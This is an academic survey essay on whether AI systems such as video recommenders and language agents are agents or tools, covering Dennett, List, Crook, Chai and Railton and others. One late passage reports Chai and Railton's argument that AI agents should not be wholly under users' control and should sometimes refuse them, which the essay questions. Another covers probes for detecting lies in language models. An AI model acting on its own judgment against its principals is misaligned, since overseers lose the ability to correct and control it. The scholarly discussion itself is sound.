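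As a compromise, the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a machine starts with only the meanings its engineers assigned to its states, but can acquire meanings of its own by learning from its environment. The number that tracks comedies in a film recommender might have such a meaning, because the system learned it from viewers' choices. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state gains its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken. Any such line would be arbitrary, and a recommender that engineers keep retraining never clearly crosses it.

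When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye may have wrongly signalled a fly or correctly signalled a small dark spot. Dennett thought that if both interpretations fit the evidence equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. He accepted that the same is true of human thoughts, but many philosophers cannot believe this.

His reply shows that a derived goal does not guarantee obedience, though not that present machines have goals. People can ignore the interests of their genes, and the robot could abandon its sleeping owner.

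### Good explanations as evidence of agency

Dennett later wrote that anything one can usefully predict from the intentional stance is "by definition" an intentional system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. For him, successfully explaining a system's behaviour by its goals is evidence that it is an agent, but is not what makes it one. Similarly, physicists accept that gravity exists because it explains so much, but they do not think gravity is just a good explanation. On List's view, people who find it useful to describe a system as an agent can still be wrong that it is one.

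List sets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** The system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent or rank how things might be.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

List offers these as conditions for free will in an everyday sense, which requires neither consciousness nor a break in the laws of nature. Courts use roughly this sense when they distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. List thinks that explaining behaviour by goals already implies the second condition. For example, political scientists who explain a vote by the voter's preferences assume that she had several parties to choose from, compared them and picked one.

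For the third condition, List uses an account of causes as difference-makers. His example is raising his arm to vote yes in a committee. His intention caused this if two statements are true:

1. Without the intention, he would not have raised his arm.
2. With the same intention in other, similar circumstances, he would also have raised it.

The exact state of his brain at that moment is too detailed to pass this test. If one neuron had fired slightly later, he would still have raised his arm.

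The two-state planner's goal passes both parts. If engineers make it maximise only the next round's minutes, it shows the user in N a calm video. If they keep the goal the same and the user switches from a laptop to a phone, it still shows an angry video. But List would probably not call the planner an agent, because he rejects simpler explanations only when they fail. One can describe a thermostat as a switch, and a chess computer as a fixed rule that assigns a move to every position. Since these descriptions work equally well, he thinks adding beliefs and choices would credit the machines with abilities they don't have.

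This looks like a disagreement with Dennett, whose main example was a chess computer. In practice, though, nobody could write out a strong program's rule position by position. List acknowledges that if the rule can be stated only by mentioning what the program maximises, the explanation may still depend on its goal. His test therefore depends on how much better the goal-based explanation is than its rivals, a difference some computer scientists have tried to measure formally. A feed with billions of learned numbers is a better candidate for agency than the planner because an observer learns very little by following its calculations step by step.

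List does not claim that any present system has free will, but the philosopher Frank Martela does. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he applied the three conditions to two agents built on language models and concluded that they met all of them.

Two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology argue in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that List's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for free will in the full sense. They think it also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which in turn requires consciousness and moral emotions. They also fear that using the term more loosely would help people evade responsibility. Much of this dispute is about what to call free will, since List also says that moral responsibility requires more than free will. But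 List's three conditions don't require the ability to revise one's goals, which is close to the ability that Ober and Tasioulas found missing in present systems.

### "It is only an algorithm"

A critic may object that talk of an AI system's goals is a convenient fiction because the system is just an algorithm. List replies that one system can have several true descriptions. A human being is a physical system in which neurons exchange electrochemical signals, and also someone who goes to work because she promised to. A computer is hardware with electricity flowing through it, a machine that carries out logical operations, and a device running a word processor. The first description is useful for repairing the computer and the last for writing a letter.

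The critic may add that an algorithm has no real alternatives, since its present state fixes its next step. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. A complete description of every logic gate in a computer may allow only one next step. But a description of the system's goals and beliefs fits many different states of the gates, and these may lead to different actions, so more than one action is possible at that level. Someone who finds this an inferior kind of freedom has to explain why human freedom is any better if physics turns out to be deterministic.

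The point about levels removes an objection but does not show that any system is an agent. A word processor can also be described accurately in several ways, none of which needs to mention goals. The case for agency has to rest on systems whose behaviour is hard to explain without them.

### Beliefs and desires in language agents

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think that language agents are such systems. Language agents are programs that surround a language model with software for observing, remembering and planning. Their main example is a 2023 experiment in which researchers set up a simulated town called Smallville and gave each inhabitant a written life story. The software records each inhabitant's observations in a long text file. The language model rates the importance of each memory, draws general conclusions from the memories and writes a plan for the day,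 which it can revise when something happens.

One inhabitant's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent visited every resident to invite them and ask what they would like to do there, then added their suggestions to the plan. To an observer who didn't know the goal, these conversations would seem mostly unrelated.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then ask what different theories of mind imply about such an agent.

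| Theory | What it takes to have beliefs and desires | Do language agents have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tending to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaving in a way that makes sense as rational, given those beliefs and desires | Yes |
| Representationalism | Having inner representations that cause behaviour roughly as common sense expects | Yes |
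| Common-sense functionalism | Having states that play the roles we ordinarily give to beliefs and desires | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | Having states that play the roles psychologists discover in people | Perhaps not |
| Wide dispositionalism | Having the right behaviour and also the right conscious experiences | A borderline case, if they are not conscious |
| Hedonic theory of desire | Being disposed to feel pleasure when a desire seems fulfilled | No desires, if they are not conscious |

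Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents satisfy representationalism unusually clearly, though it might seem the hardest of the first four to satisfy because it makes demands on what happens inside the system. The agents' memories are English sentences, which can be true or false, and these sentences directly affect what the agents do.

Searle would object that the sentences in the file have only derived intentionality. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer as Dennett did, but their conclusion would then depend on his argument about evolution as well as on the theories in the table.

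There is also a risk of counting too many systems as agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that, on some versions of narrow dispositionalism, even a simple system trained by reinforcement learning could have beliefs. The two-state planner would then qualify. Interpretationists can exclude thermostats, and perhaps the planner, by requiring that beliefs and desires explain a system's behavior better than its design does. This requirement brings them close to List's view.

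### The objection from inconsistent answers

A language agent's goals are stored in a readable file, but its language model is much harder to interpret. The model may agree with a claim when one user asks about it and reject it when another user words the question differently, in which case its answers don't look like reports of stable beliefs. In a 2021 paper, Emily Bender and colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, compared language models to encyclopedias. Someone might say that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda, but only as a figure of speech.

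Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that such arguments confuse what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next word, but one good way to predict how a sentence about Burundi will continue is to represent where Burundi is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to evolution, which rewards organisms for leaving descendants. People still form many true beliefs, because true beliefs, such as where to find food, help them do that. Whether language models do something similar is therefore largely a question for experiments.

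List cites an experiment which found that language models had learned representations of space and time that held up when researchers reworded the prompts. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the sceptical explanation that models get by on memorised text and shallow shortcuts.

The reply establishes that a language model could have beliefs, but not that its answers express them. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like state, all of which are matters of degree. The state should be mostly accurate on questions the model ought to be able to answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence makes no difference, though people aren't perfectly coherent either. It should take the same form across subjects, from geography to arithmetic, and the model has to use it.

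An example from their earlier paper shows why use matters. If your uncle is always wrong about share prices, you can forecast them very well by reversing whatever he says. Your forecasts depend entirely on information from him, but they are not his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a researcher may extract accurate information from a model that the model itself does not act on.

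Researchers look for such states with probes, which are small programs that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a sentence as true. On a set of common facts, one type of probe was right more than 80% of the time. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", it was right only 40–60% of the time. The probe had apparently detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. This result is stronger evidence about the probe than about the model, which may have had beliefs that the probe missed.

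Role-play makes it even harder to detect a language model's falsehoods. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight lie-detection probes on the 8,916 answers they collected. Many of the probes failed to identify the falsehoods reliably.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representations, because a belief is correct only if it is true. A model playing a conspiracy theorist needs to represent what such a person would say, and it can do this well even when what it says is false. To tell whether the model has beliefs, one would have to find out whether it also represents what is true and uses that when it isn't playing a part. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, concludes that present methods cannot support confident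 claims about this. But if a model's beliefs are unstable, that could also be a reason to build a better model.

### The argument for building comprehensible agents

List's argument about design can be set out in four steps:

1. People need to know why a system did one thing and not another, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction when it should have stopped.
2. The answers that people find most intelligible usually cite what the system was trying to do and what it took to be the case.
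3. Such answers are true only if the system has stable states that work like goals and beliefs, and if these states drive what it does.
4. So engineers have a reason to build systems with such states.

For the first two steps, List draws on the AI researcher Tim Miller. Miller argues that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. He also expects people to want machines explained in the terms they use to explain each other.

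Engineers could train the two-state planner as Ie and colleagues trained theirs, so that it gives each video a single score. The only explanation available for why it showed the angry video first would then be that the angry video scored 88 and the calm one 78. Engineers could instead have the planner store three things separately: a prediction that angry videos move users to H, a prediction of how long users watch in each state, and the instruction to maximise total minutes. The explanation would then be that the planner predicted the user would move to H and watch more there. An engineer could check this by changing the first prediction so that the user stays in N. If the explanation is right, the planner will switch to the calm video.

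Both versions show the same videos, so the second is no better for users. It only makes it much harder for the company to overlook how the planner gains viewing time.

List's proposal goes beyond talking as if machines had goals, because it allows for such a check. A feed can put "because you like cooking" under a video that it selected for some other reason. Herrmann and Levinstein worry about a language model that interviews job applicants and gives respectable reasons for recommendations it actually based on race or gender. We can talk as if a system had certain goals whenever they fit what it has done, but saying that those goals drive its behaviour also implies a claim about what it would do if they changed, and that claim can turn out to be false.

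X's ranking formula has roughly the form that List wants. The probabilities work like beliefs about how the user will respond, and the weights work like desires for those responses. The formula multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results, which is how decision theorists calculate the expected value of a choice. We can explain why one post outranked another, for example because the user seemed more likely to reply to it and replies carried a large weight. But we can't explain the probabilities themselves in this way, because they come from a neural network that doesn't have this structure.

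Pinterest's system is harder to explain in this way because its goal of bringing users back is encoded in the training rewards. Someone who examined only the finished models might find predictions about saved images without learning why the company cared about them.

The second step of List's argument is the easiest to resist. A person whose loan application fails may want to know whether her income or her credit history was decisive, and does not need to know about the system's beliefs. If an alarm clock rings at seven, the best explanation is that somebody set it for seven. Explaining a system by its goals becomes valuable when the system is too complex for explanations like these, but someone who views algorithmic systems as tools can answer that engineers should then build simpler ones. List's argument is more persuasive when a simpler system could not do the job.

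### Degrees of agency and human responsibility

Chan and colleagues have a different reason for calling algorithmic systems agents. They want to correct the common assumption that developers fully control what their systems do. They list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions about how to reach it.
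- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with the example of writing a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type in the queries, choose the papers, read them and write the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and the user may be unable to tell it which papers matter. Autonomy alone doesn't make a system an agent in their view. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they do only what their makers intended, within the factory.

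By these measures, an ordinary one-step feed is already fairly agentic. Nobody tells it which features of a video to look for or approves its choices before they reach the screen, and it acts as if engagement were its goal. A feed that plans several steps ahead also has the fourth characteristic, long-term planning. Systems can also become more agentic without anyone intending it. Chan and colleagues point out that language models were trained only to predict text, yet asking one to think step by step greatly improved its sequential reasoning, which is useful for long tasks.

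This view differs from Bryson's mainly over the effects of calling a machine an agent. Bryson fears that doing so will let companies escape blame. Chan and colleagues share her concern, but they think that denying machines' agency makes it harder to notice when people are handing over decisions to them. They compare developers to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring even though it was the employee who acted and caused the harm.

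They also cite a survey about fictional AI robots, in which respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible and did not usually regard the robots as moral agents. This suggests that ordinary people can distinguish agency from moral responsibility, though a survey about fiction can't show whether a company's lawyers could deflect blame after a real accident.

Chan and colleagues list these characteristics as warning signs, whereas List gives engineers a reason to strengthen one of them. These positions don't conflict in the case of the two-state planner, because the version with a stored goal behaves exactly like the version with a single score and is therefore no more agentic. But if engineers gave stable goals to a language model whose answers vary with the wording of the question, its behaviour would become easier to explain, and it would also pursue those goals more consistently,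 including any that the engineers had got wrong.

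## The view that the choice between agent and tool is false

Those who argue for tools and those who argue for comprehensible agents both assume that people will understand a system better once they know which of the two it is. Crook thinks neither word helps much in understanding a recommender system. Such a system has some properties of an agent to a high degree and others hardly at all, and he argues that this mixture is itself a hazard because people have no experience of anything like it. Other writers reject the choice because they think AI is more like a market, a library or a place where people live than like a hammer or a person.

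### Eight dimensions of agency

Crook collected the properties that philosophers, biologists, psychologists, social scientists and AI researchers associate with agency, then merged overlapping ones to get eight. A system's agential profile is the degree to which it has each of them. His main example is a realistic version of the two-state planner: a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose videos on a platform like YouTube, with watch time as its reward.

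| Dimension | Meaning | Crook's score for the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about a particular result in varied situations | High: training shapes all its choices towards watch time |
| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | High: training adjusts the whole network for one objective |
| Learning | Changing with experience | Fairly high: it copes with sparse data, but needs more examples than an animal and can't transfer what it learns to other tasks |
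| Flexibility | Adapting to the context | Moderate to high: it adapts to each user, but can't invent new kinds of action |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without a prompt | Low to moderate: nobody supervises its choices, but it acts only when a user does |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate: it can plan a sequence, but has no lasting memory |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on one's own goals and reasons | Very low |
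| Embodiment | Having a body in an environment | Very low |

Crook means these scores as rough estimates, and some depend on his choice of example. X's feed, in which filters and fixed weights surround the trained network, would score lower on structural coherence. The score for temporal coherence could also be higher, since platforms store each user's history and give it to the model again at every visit.

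A profile of scores makes it possible to describe a design change without deciding whether it turned an agent into a tool. For example, setting the planner's discount factor to zero lowers its temporal coherence score but leaves most of the others unchanged.

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that it makes no sense to measure how much agency a machine has, because agency is something people attribute to one another in particular social situations. They cite an experiment in which some people found a chatbot agent-like and others did not. Like Bryson, they suspect that talk of machine agency helps companies avoid blame.

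Crook can accept much of this. He separates whether people recognize a system's agency from what properties the system has, and he scores only the properties. If we stopped using the word "agency", the recommender would still learn from its users and adapt to them. The objection is stronger against adding the eight scores into a single total, which Crook doesn't do.

### Recognising an agent and dealing with one

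According to the psychological research that Crook draws on, people recognise agents automatically. They usually do so from some combination of a body, movement that starts by itself, persistence over time and signs of pursuing a goal.

Crook uses "negotiating" an agent to mean continuing to achieve one's own goals while interacting with it. For example, a runner who meets a stray dog slows down, and may choose another route if it growls. The dog's body and its ability to move by itself make it easy to recognise as an agent and also a threat to the run. But people are harder to deal with than dogs partly because they learn quickly, adapt and pursue their goals effectively, and nobody can see these abilities at a glance.

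A recommender has the hidden abilities of an agent without most of the visible signs. Crook expects that users will therefore fail to ask how it might undermine their goals, a question they would ask about a salesman. This makes them more likely to form habits they would reject on reflection, since people form habits more easily when they stop monitoring what they do.

Goal-directedness complicates this account because it both helps people recognise an agent and makes the agent harder to deal with. When a recommender is highly goal-directed, users probably fail to notice because they rarely see the evidence. A viewer sees a series of videos that each seem to match her interests, while the company can see that the same system increases viewing time across millions of people.

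### When a system works against its user

None of this would matter much if the recommender only helped people get what they wanted. Crook therefore defines an adversarial system in terms of higher-order goals. These are aims, such as staying healthy or doing well at work, that people choose consciously, reconsider from time to time, and use to judge whether a day went well. Crook argues that without this idea, we would have to say that people always do what they prefer unless somebody forces them.

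System A is adversarial towards system B if A acts as though it were maximising some measure, and the value of that measure depends on B acting against B's higher-order goals. Roughly, an action x goes against a goal y if there was a reasonable alternative x′ that would have made the goal more likely:

P(y | x) < P(y | x′)

Suppose someone wants to be asleep by eleven. Watching another video at half past ten makes this less likely than closing the app would, so it goes against her goal.

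The definition concerns only behaviour, so neither the system nor its makers need to intend harm. It also applies only to pairs of systems. The same two-state planner is adversarial towards a user who would, on reflection, prefer 50 minutes of video to 88, but not towards someone who is ill in bed and wants to watch all day.

The planner's total includes every minute of viewing, whether or not the user regrets it, so it depends on regretted behaviour only in the sense that some of those minutes are regretted. In this loose sense, a supermarket that puts sweets beside the till is also adversarial towards some of its customers. Crook therefore needs further conditions to show that a recommender's agential profile contributes to the harm.

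### Four conditions, applied to compulsive viewing

Crook proposes that a system's profile helps explain a harm if four conditions hold:

1. The person suffers the harm because she acts against her higher-order goals while interacting with the system.
2. The system is adversarial towards her.
3. The harm would have been absent or milder if the system had lacked its agential properties, such as learning and flexibility.
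4. The harm would have been absent or milder if she had recognised the system as an agent.

He then applies the conditions to people who cannot limit their use of video feeds as much as they want. For the first condition, he cites evidence that many people spend more time on these platforms than they would like, and that excessive use is associated with poorer mental health. The evidence about unwanted time matters more to his argument. The link with mental health is a correlation, and unhappy people may watch more.

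He thinks the second condition probably holds too. Advertising platforms depend on people's attention, and their systems behave as if they maximise time spent, or something close to it, even where companies keep the exact objective secret. This makes a system adversarial only towards people who watch more than they want to, so the second condition depends on the first.

For the third condition, Crook cites Hasan and colleagues, who found in 2018 that recommender systems contributed to excessive use of video sites. Cao and colleagues reported in 2020 that personalisation increased people's attachment to social media and led to addictive behaviour. But video sites also have features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which could keep people watching even if the recommender were very crude. To establish the third condition, one would have to keep the videos and these features the same while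 changing only how well the system pursues its objective.

Crook calls the fourth condition the most contentious, because it is hard to say what recognising a system as an agent involves, and harder to measure it. If only this condition failed, the recommender's abilities would still help explain compulsive viewing, but its lack of a body and of other visible signs of agency would not.

### Experiments on what people call a system

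Crook's evidence for the fourth condition comes from experiments in which researchers varied how they described a system. If a word that suggests more agency makes people more careful, failing to recognise agency might make them less careful.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two such experiments. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "robot" and "computer program", and rated what it referred to. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, and as less controllable than a computer, a robot or a computer program. The choice of term accounted for 14% of the variation in how human-like the system seemed. It did not significantly affect whether people thought the system would do better than a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather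 to diagnosing mental illness.

In the second experiment, 622 people read about an employee, Chris. A human manager or a system either assigned him factory maintenance work or evaluated his customer calls. Everyone read that the decision-maker acted "autonomously without human intervention", and only its name varied. Overall, people trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model".

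This partly fits Crook's prediction, since people were warier of a term they associated with human-like qualities. But "robot" suggests an agent at least as strongly as "artificial intelligence" does, and people trusted it more. Langer and colleagues didn't test the words "tool" or "agent". The participants were judging a decision about someone else, and none of them used a real system.

In *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, Candrian and Scherer (2023) had participants make a forecast in each of twelve rounds, aided by a forecast they believed came from either an "AI" or an "algorithmic" system. Within each task, the two groups received equally accurate forecasts, which were nearly perfect except in the sixth round, when they were off by about 20%. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every round.

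| Forecasting task | Participants | Trust in "AI" after the error | Trust in "algorithmic" system after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' grades | 286 | 67 | 57 |
| Stock prices | 657, shared with the next row | 66 | 59 |
| Cryptocurrency prices | | 68 | 65 (not a significant difference) |
| Stock prices, later experiment | 561 | 65 | 60 |

Here the more agent-like label, "AI", made people less cautious. Candrian and Scherer explain that participants expected an algorithm to repeat its mistake but thought an AI could learn from it. In the last experiment, giving a reason for the error helped people regain trust in the algorithm faster but made no difference for the AI.

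Candrian and Scherer acknowledge that they also described the AI as self-learning and the algorithm as rule-based, so participants may have been responding to these descriptions and not to the labels. The results still count against a simple rule that people become more careful when a system seems more like an agent. They don't refute Crook, because the forecaster was trying to help, and the ability to learn that reassures people in an adviser worries them in an opponent.

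These experiments measured trust in a system's decisions or predictions, while Crook is concerned with whether people protect their own goals. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, notes that most research on trust concerns systems that only recommend or inform. It adds that when an agent sends an email, the user has to judge both whether the text is correct and whether the agent should have sent it at all.

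A direct test of the fourth condition would use a real feed. Users would first say how long they wanted to spend on it each day. One group would see a notice that the feed was an agent trying to keep them watching, another would see a notice that the company had set it up to keep them watching, and a third would see no notice. If both notices were equally effective in helping users keep to their chosen time, the benefit would have come from knowing about the conflict of interest, and recognising the software as an agent would have added nothing. This result would suit defenders of the tool view, who want people to pay attention to the company.

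### Seeing too much agency

People may make the opposite mistake with chatbots, which converse, call themselves "I" and seem to have personalities. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes how this style leads people to apply the social rules they use with each other. This, along with the convenience and confident manner of AI agents, makes users less critical, and they may accept even malicious suggestions as though they came from a trusted partner.

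This is awkward for Crook's account, since people here drop their guard because the system seems like someone. He could reply that recognising an agent makes people careful only when they think its goals may conflict with their own. Most people are guarded with a salesman but not with a friend. But if so, telling users a feed's objective may be more useful than telling them it is an agent.

Crook treats underestimating and overestimating agency as two forms of the same error, which people make in different situations. He thinks no familiar concept, including "tool" and "agent," leads people to reason well about current AI systems. He therefore wants to move beyond the dichotomy rather than sort systems into it more strictly.

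Crook suggests that if experiments show that clear cues make people more careful, the law could require companies to tell users when they are dealing with a partly agential system. But he also says that quick judgments of agency may be all-or-nothing. A notice that leads people to see a system as an agent might therefore help them resist a feed but also make them trust a chatbot too much.

Systems with different profiles may need different remedies. Designers could make it easier to see that a feed is pursuing an objective, for instance by showing users how much longer they have watched than they intended. With a chatbot, they could remove the humanlike touches that Dennett called false advertising.

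### Seven capacities that work together

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton also use the term "agential profile", but for a different list. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, identify seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. **Representation:** detecting and representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it.
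2. **Goal-directedness:** having goals or values and using its resources to pursue them.
3. **Expectation:** combining the first two to estimate how valuable each action would be.
4. **Decision-making:** choosing and starting an action on the basis of such estimates.
5. **Planning and self-monitoring:** forming and carrying out a sequence of actions over time.
6. **Learning:** comparing what happened with what it expected, and revising its expectations.
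7. **Autonomy:** doing all this more or less without outside control.

Because these capacities work together as a whole, Chai and Railton are willing to call very simple things agents, as long as we remember how limited they are. The larva of a sponge has no real nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand might follow the same path, but only because the current carried it. Chai and Railton also count a robotic vacuum cleaner as an agent, since it can learn the layout of a room and turn itself on when the floor is dusty.

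A vacuum cleaner is also a tool, so on this view something can be both an agent and a tool. The textbook definition of an agent allows this too. The two-state planner has most of the seven capacities in a simple form, and a real recommender also learns.

The planner looks much more like an agent on this list than on Crook's, because Chai and Railton leave out having a body and include self-reflection only for more sophisticated agents. Crook expects other reasonable choices of dimensions to show the gap he describes between recognising an agent and dealing with one. This list doesn't clearly show it, because it consists mostly of abilities that help a system solve problems and includes little that makes an agent easy to spot. The two lists address different questions, so a system has no single correct profile.

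Chai and Railton also draw a much bolder conclusion about design, that it would be unsafe to put capable systems wholly under their users' control, because some users are malicious. As children grow up, they need to judge situations for themselves and sometimes refuse what adults ask. Similarly, Chai and Railton want AI agents to recognise dangerous situations and follow widely shared principles, such as those against coercion and deception. They want people to be trained too, much as drivers have to learn and pass a test before using the roads. A recommender built this way would give some weight to harm to viewers, even if the company had not asked it to.

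Chai and Railton admit that this is risky. People understand AI agents less well than they understand each other, and evolution has not given these systems anything like the human inclination to cooperate. Someone who thinks AI should be built as a tool would take this as a reason to give the systems less independence. Chai and Railton answer that it is probably wishful thinking to expect people to control the development of capable agents indefinitely. But this prediction doesn't follow from the seven capacities. Engineers who accept the list could use it to build a system that represents and plans well but has little autonomy.

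### Technologies like markets and libraries

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use and organise information that others have produced. They reject the word "agent" for today's models more firmly than Crook does, but they also don't think of a model as an instrument that serves one person's purposes.

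Market prices are the clearest example that supporters of this view give. A baker doesn't need to know about the harvest, the cost of fuel or the demand for bread abroad, because the price of flour summarises all of them. This summary leaves out a lot but is still useful. In the same way, a language model summarises an enormous amount of text and can rework it on request. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

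Farrell and colleagues think people mistake models for agents because it is hard to think about anything so large. People also talk about markets and states as if they were agents. People have always used invented characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, to pass on what they know, and chatbots continue that practice.

The argument is about large models, but it partly applies to recommenders, which summarise what millions of people have watched. The comparison with markets is weaker in one respect, because the company behind a feed chooses the feed's objective, while no single company decides what a market price should measure.

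The comparison is less convincing for systems that carry out tasks. Farrell and colleagues contrast large models with people and animals, which act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and set new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do the same one day, but in March 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from human abilities. Companies now use language models in coding agents. Chai and Railton describe how these agents plan, remember and operate other software. The agents still get their goals mostly from people, but they do far more than a library catalogue. A model can summarise human culture and also be part of an agent, much as a person can learn nearly everything from books and still act.

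Farrell and colleagues look to institutions as a guide to design. Print led to editors, peer review and libel laws, and banking led to deposit insurance. People had to create these institutions and keep revising them. Farrell and colleagues also point out that prices can leave out harms such as carbon emissions, which a carbon tax can add back. Watch time similarly leaves out viewers' regret. Regulators could require platforms to measure regret and count it against a video, which would change the feed whether or not the feed is an agent.

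### AI as an environment

In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, Michael Sacasas, who writes about technology and culture, objects mainly to the word "just" in "just a tool". People who use this phrase usually mean that technology is neutral and that everything depends on using it well. Sacasas answers that a person can pick up a tool and put it down, whereas AI is an environment that surrounds people. It changes how they perceive and judge things, whatever they use it for.

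He draws on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who thought that a medium affects people far more than its content does, and on the social critic Ivan Illich. Illich came to believe that the age of tools had given way to an age of systems around the middle of the twentieth century, and that people cannot stand outside a system the way they can stand apart from a tool.

Sacasas acknowledges that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. One reader at a company with 600,000 employees told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. He also regards nearly twenty years of smartphones and social media as an experiment that showed that vigilance does little to protect people. His argument is most persuasive where one person's choice changes little. For example, someone who deletes a video app still lives among friends who get their news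 and jokes from it.

Crook expects people to protect their goals better once they recognise what they are dealing with, but Sacasas thinks that confidence in their own vigilance probably makes things worse. If the experiment with notices on a real feed found that people who saw a notice felt more in control but watched for just as long, that would favour Sacasas's view.

His remedy is to train perception, an ascetic discipline, as he calls it, that goes beyond learning facts about the media. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that such technologies deform even the most vigilant users, because if that were literally true, no training could work. The weaker claim that people can resist an environment for a while, but not constantly, is more plausible. In that case, designers would do better to build in stopping points and places without the feed than to rely on warnings that users have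 to keep heeding.

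## Whether a system that is best explained by goals really has them

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees and turns it off when the room warms up. Someone who assumes that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, and that it believes the room is too cold, will correctly predict that it will turn the heating on. If a system has goals whenever goals explain its behaviour well, the thermostat seems to have them. Critics conclude that Dennett's intentional stance attributes goals to far too many systems.

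Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one could credit even poor candidates with goals. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

The same problem appears in mathematical form in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers watch what a system does and try to work out which reward it is maximising. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because then no action is better than any other. Behaviour alone can't rule out such empty goals, so excluding them requires a further principle.

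### Three ways to exclude the thermostat

Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs and desires to the thermostat. He saw no sharp line between it and a person, because beliefs and desires explain the behaviour of the many systems in between increasingly well. But he required an intentional system to be "usefully and voluminously predictable" from its goals. We can use a thermostat's goal to predict only when the heating will go on and off, and we can predict that as easily by calling it a switch. We can use a chess program's goal of winning to predict good moves in positions that nobody has seen before. The two-state planner is closer to the thermostat, since anyone with the table of minutes can do the same calculation. If a language-model agent has to book a journey, we can use that goal to predict much of what it will do, such as looking up timetables and trying again if a website fails.

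In the 2024 draft of his paper, List set a stricter standard. We should see a system as making choices only if this is "explanatorily indispensable". The thermostat, the chess computer and the planner all fail this test, because simpler descriptions of them work just as well. A language-model agent has a better chance of passing, since nobody could write out its behaviour as a fixed rule. In the final version, List asks only whether we have "good explanatory reasons" to see the system as an agent. The chess computer can meet this standard more easily, because its programmers have good reason to ask what it is trying to achieve, even though a complete rule for its behaviour exists in principle.

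The computer scientist Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a more formal standard. They count a system as an agent if mentioning an objective makes a description of its behaviour much shorter. For example, "It plays the move most likely to win" replaces a very long list of positions and moves. But a thermostat or a two-state feed has so few possible behaviours that mentioning an objective barely shortens the description, even though the system may have one.

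All three standards have another weakness. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfect for reducing the flow of water, and "it is trying to stop the water" describes what it does. To show that the fit is accidental, one has to ask what the rock would do if the pipe were wider.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

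Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Unlike a rock, a company that sets a price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

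0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose researchers now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left, while one that was running right out of habit will not.

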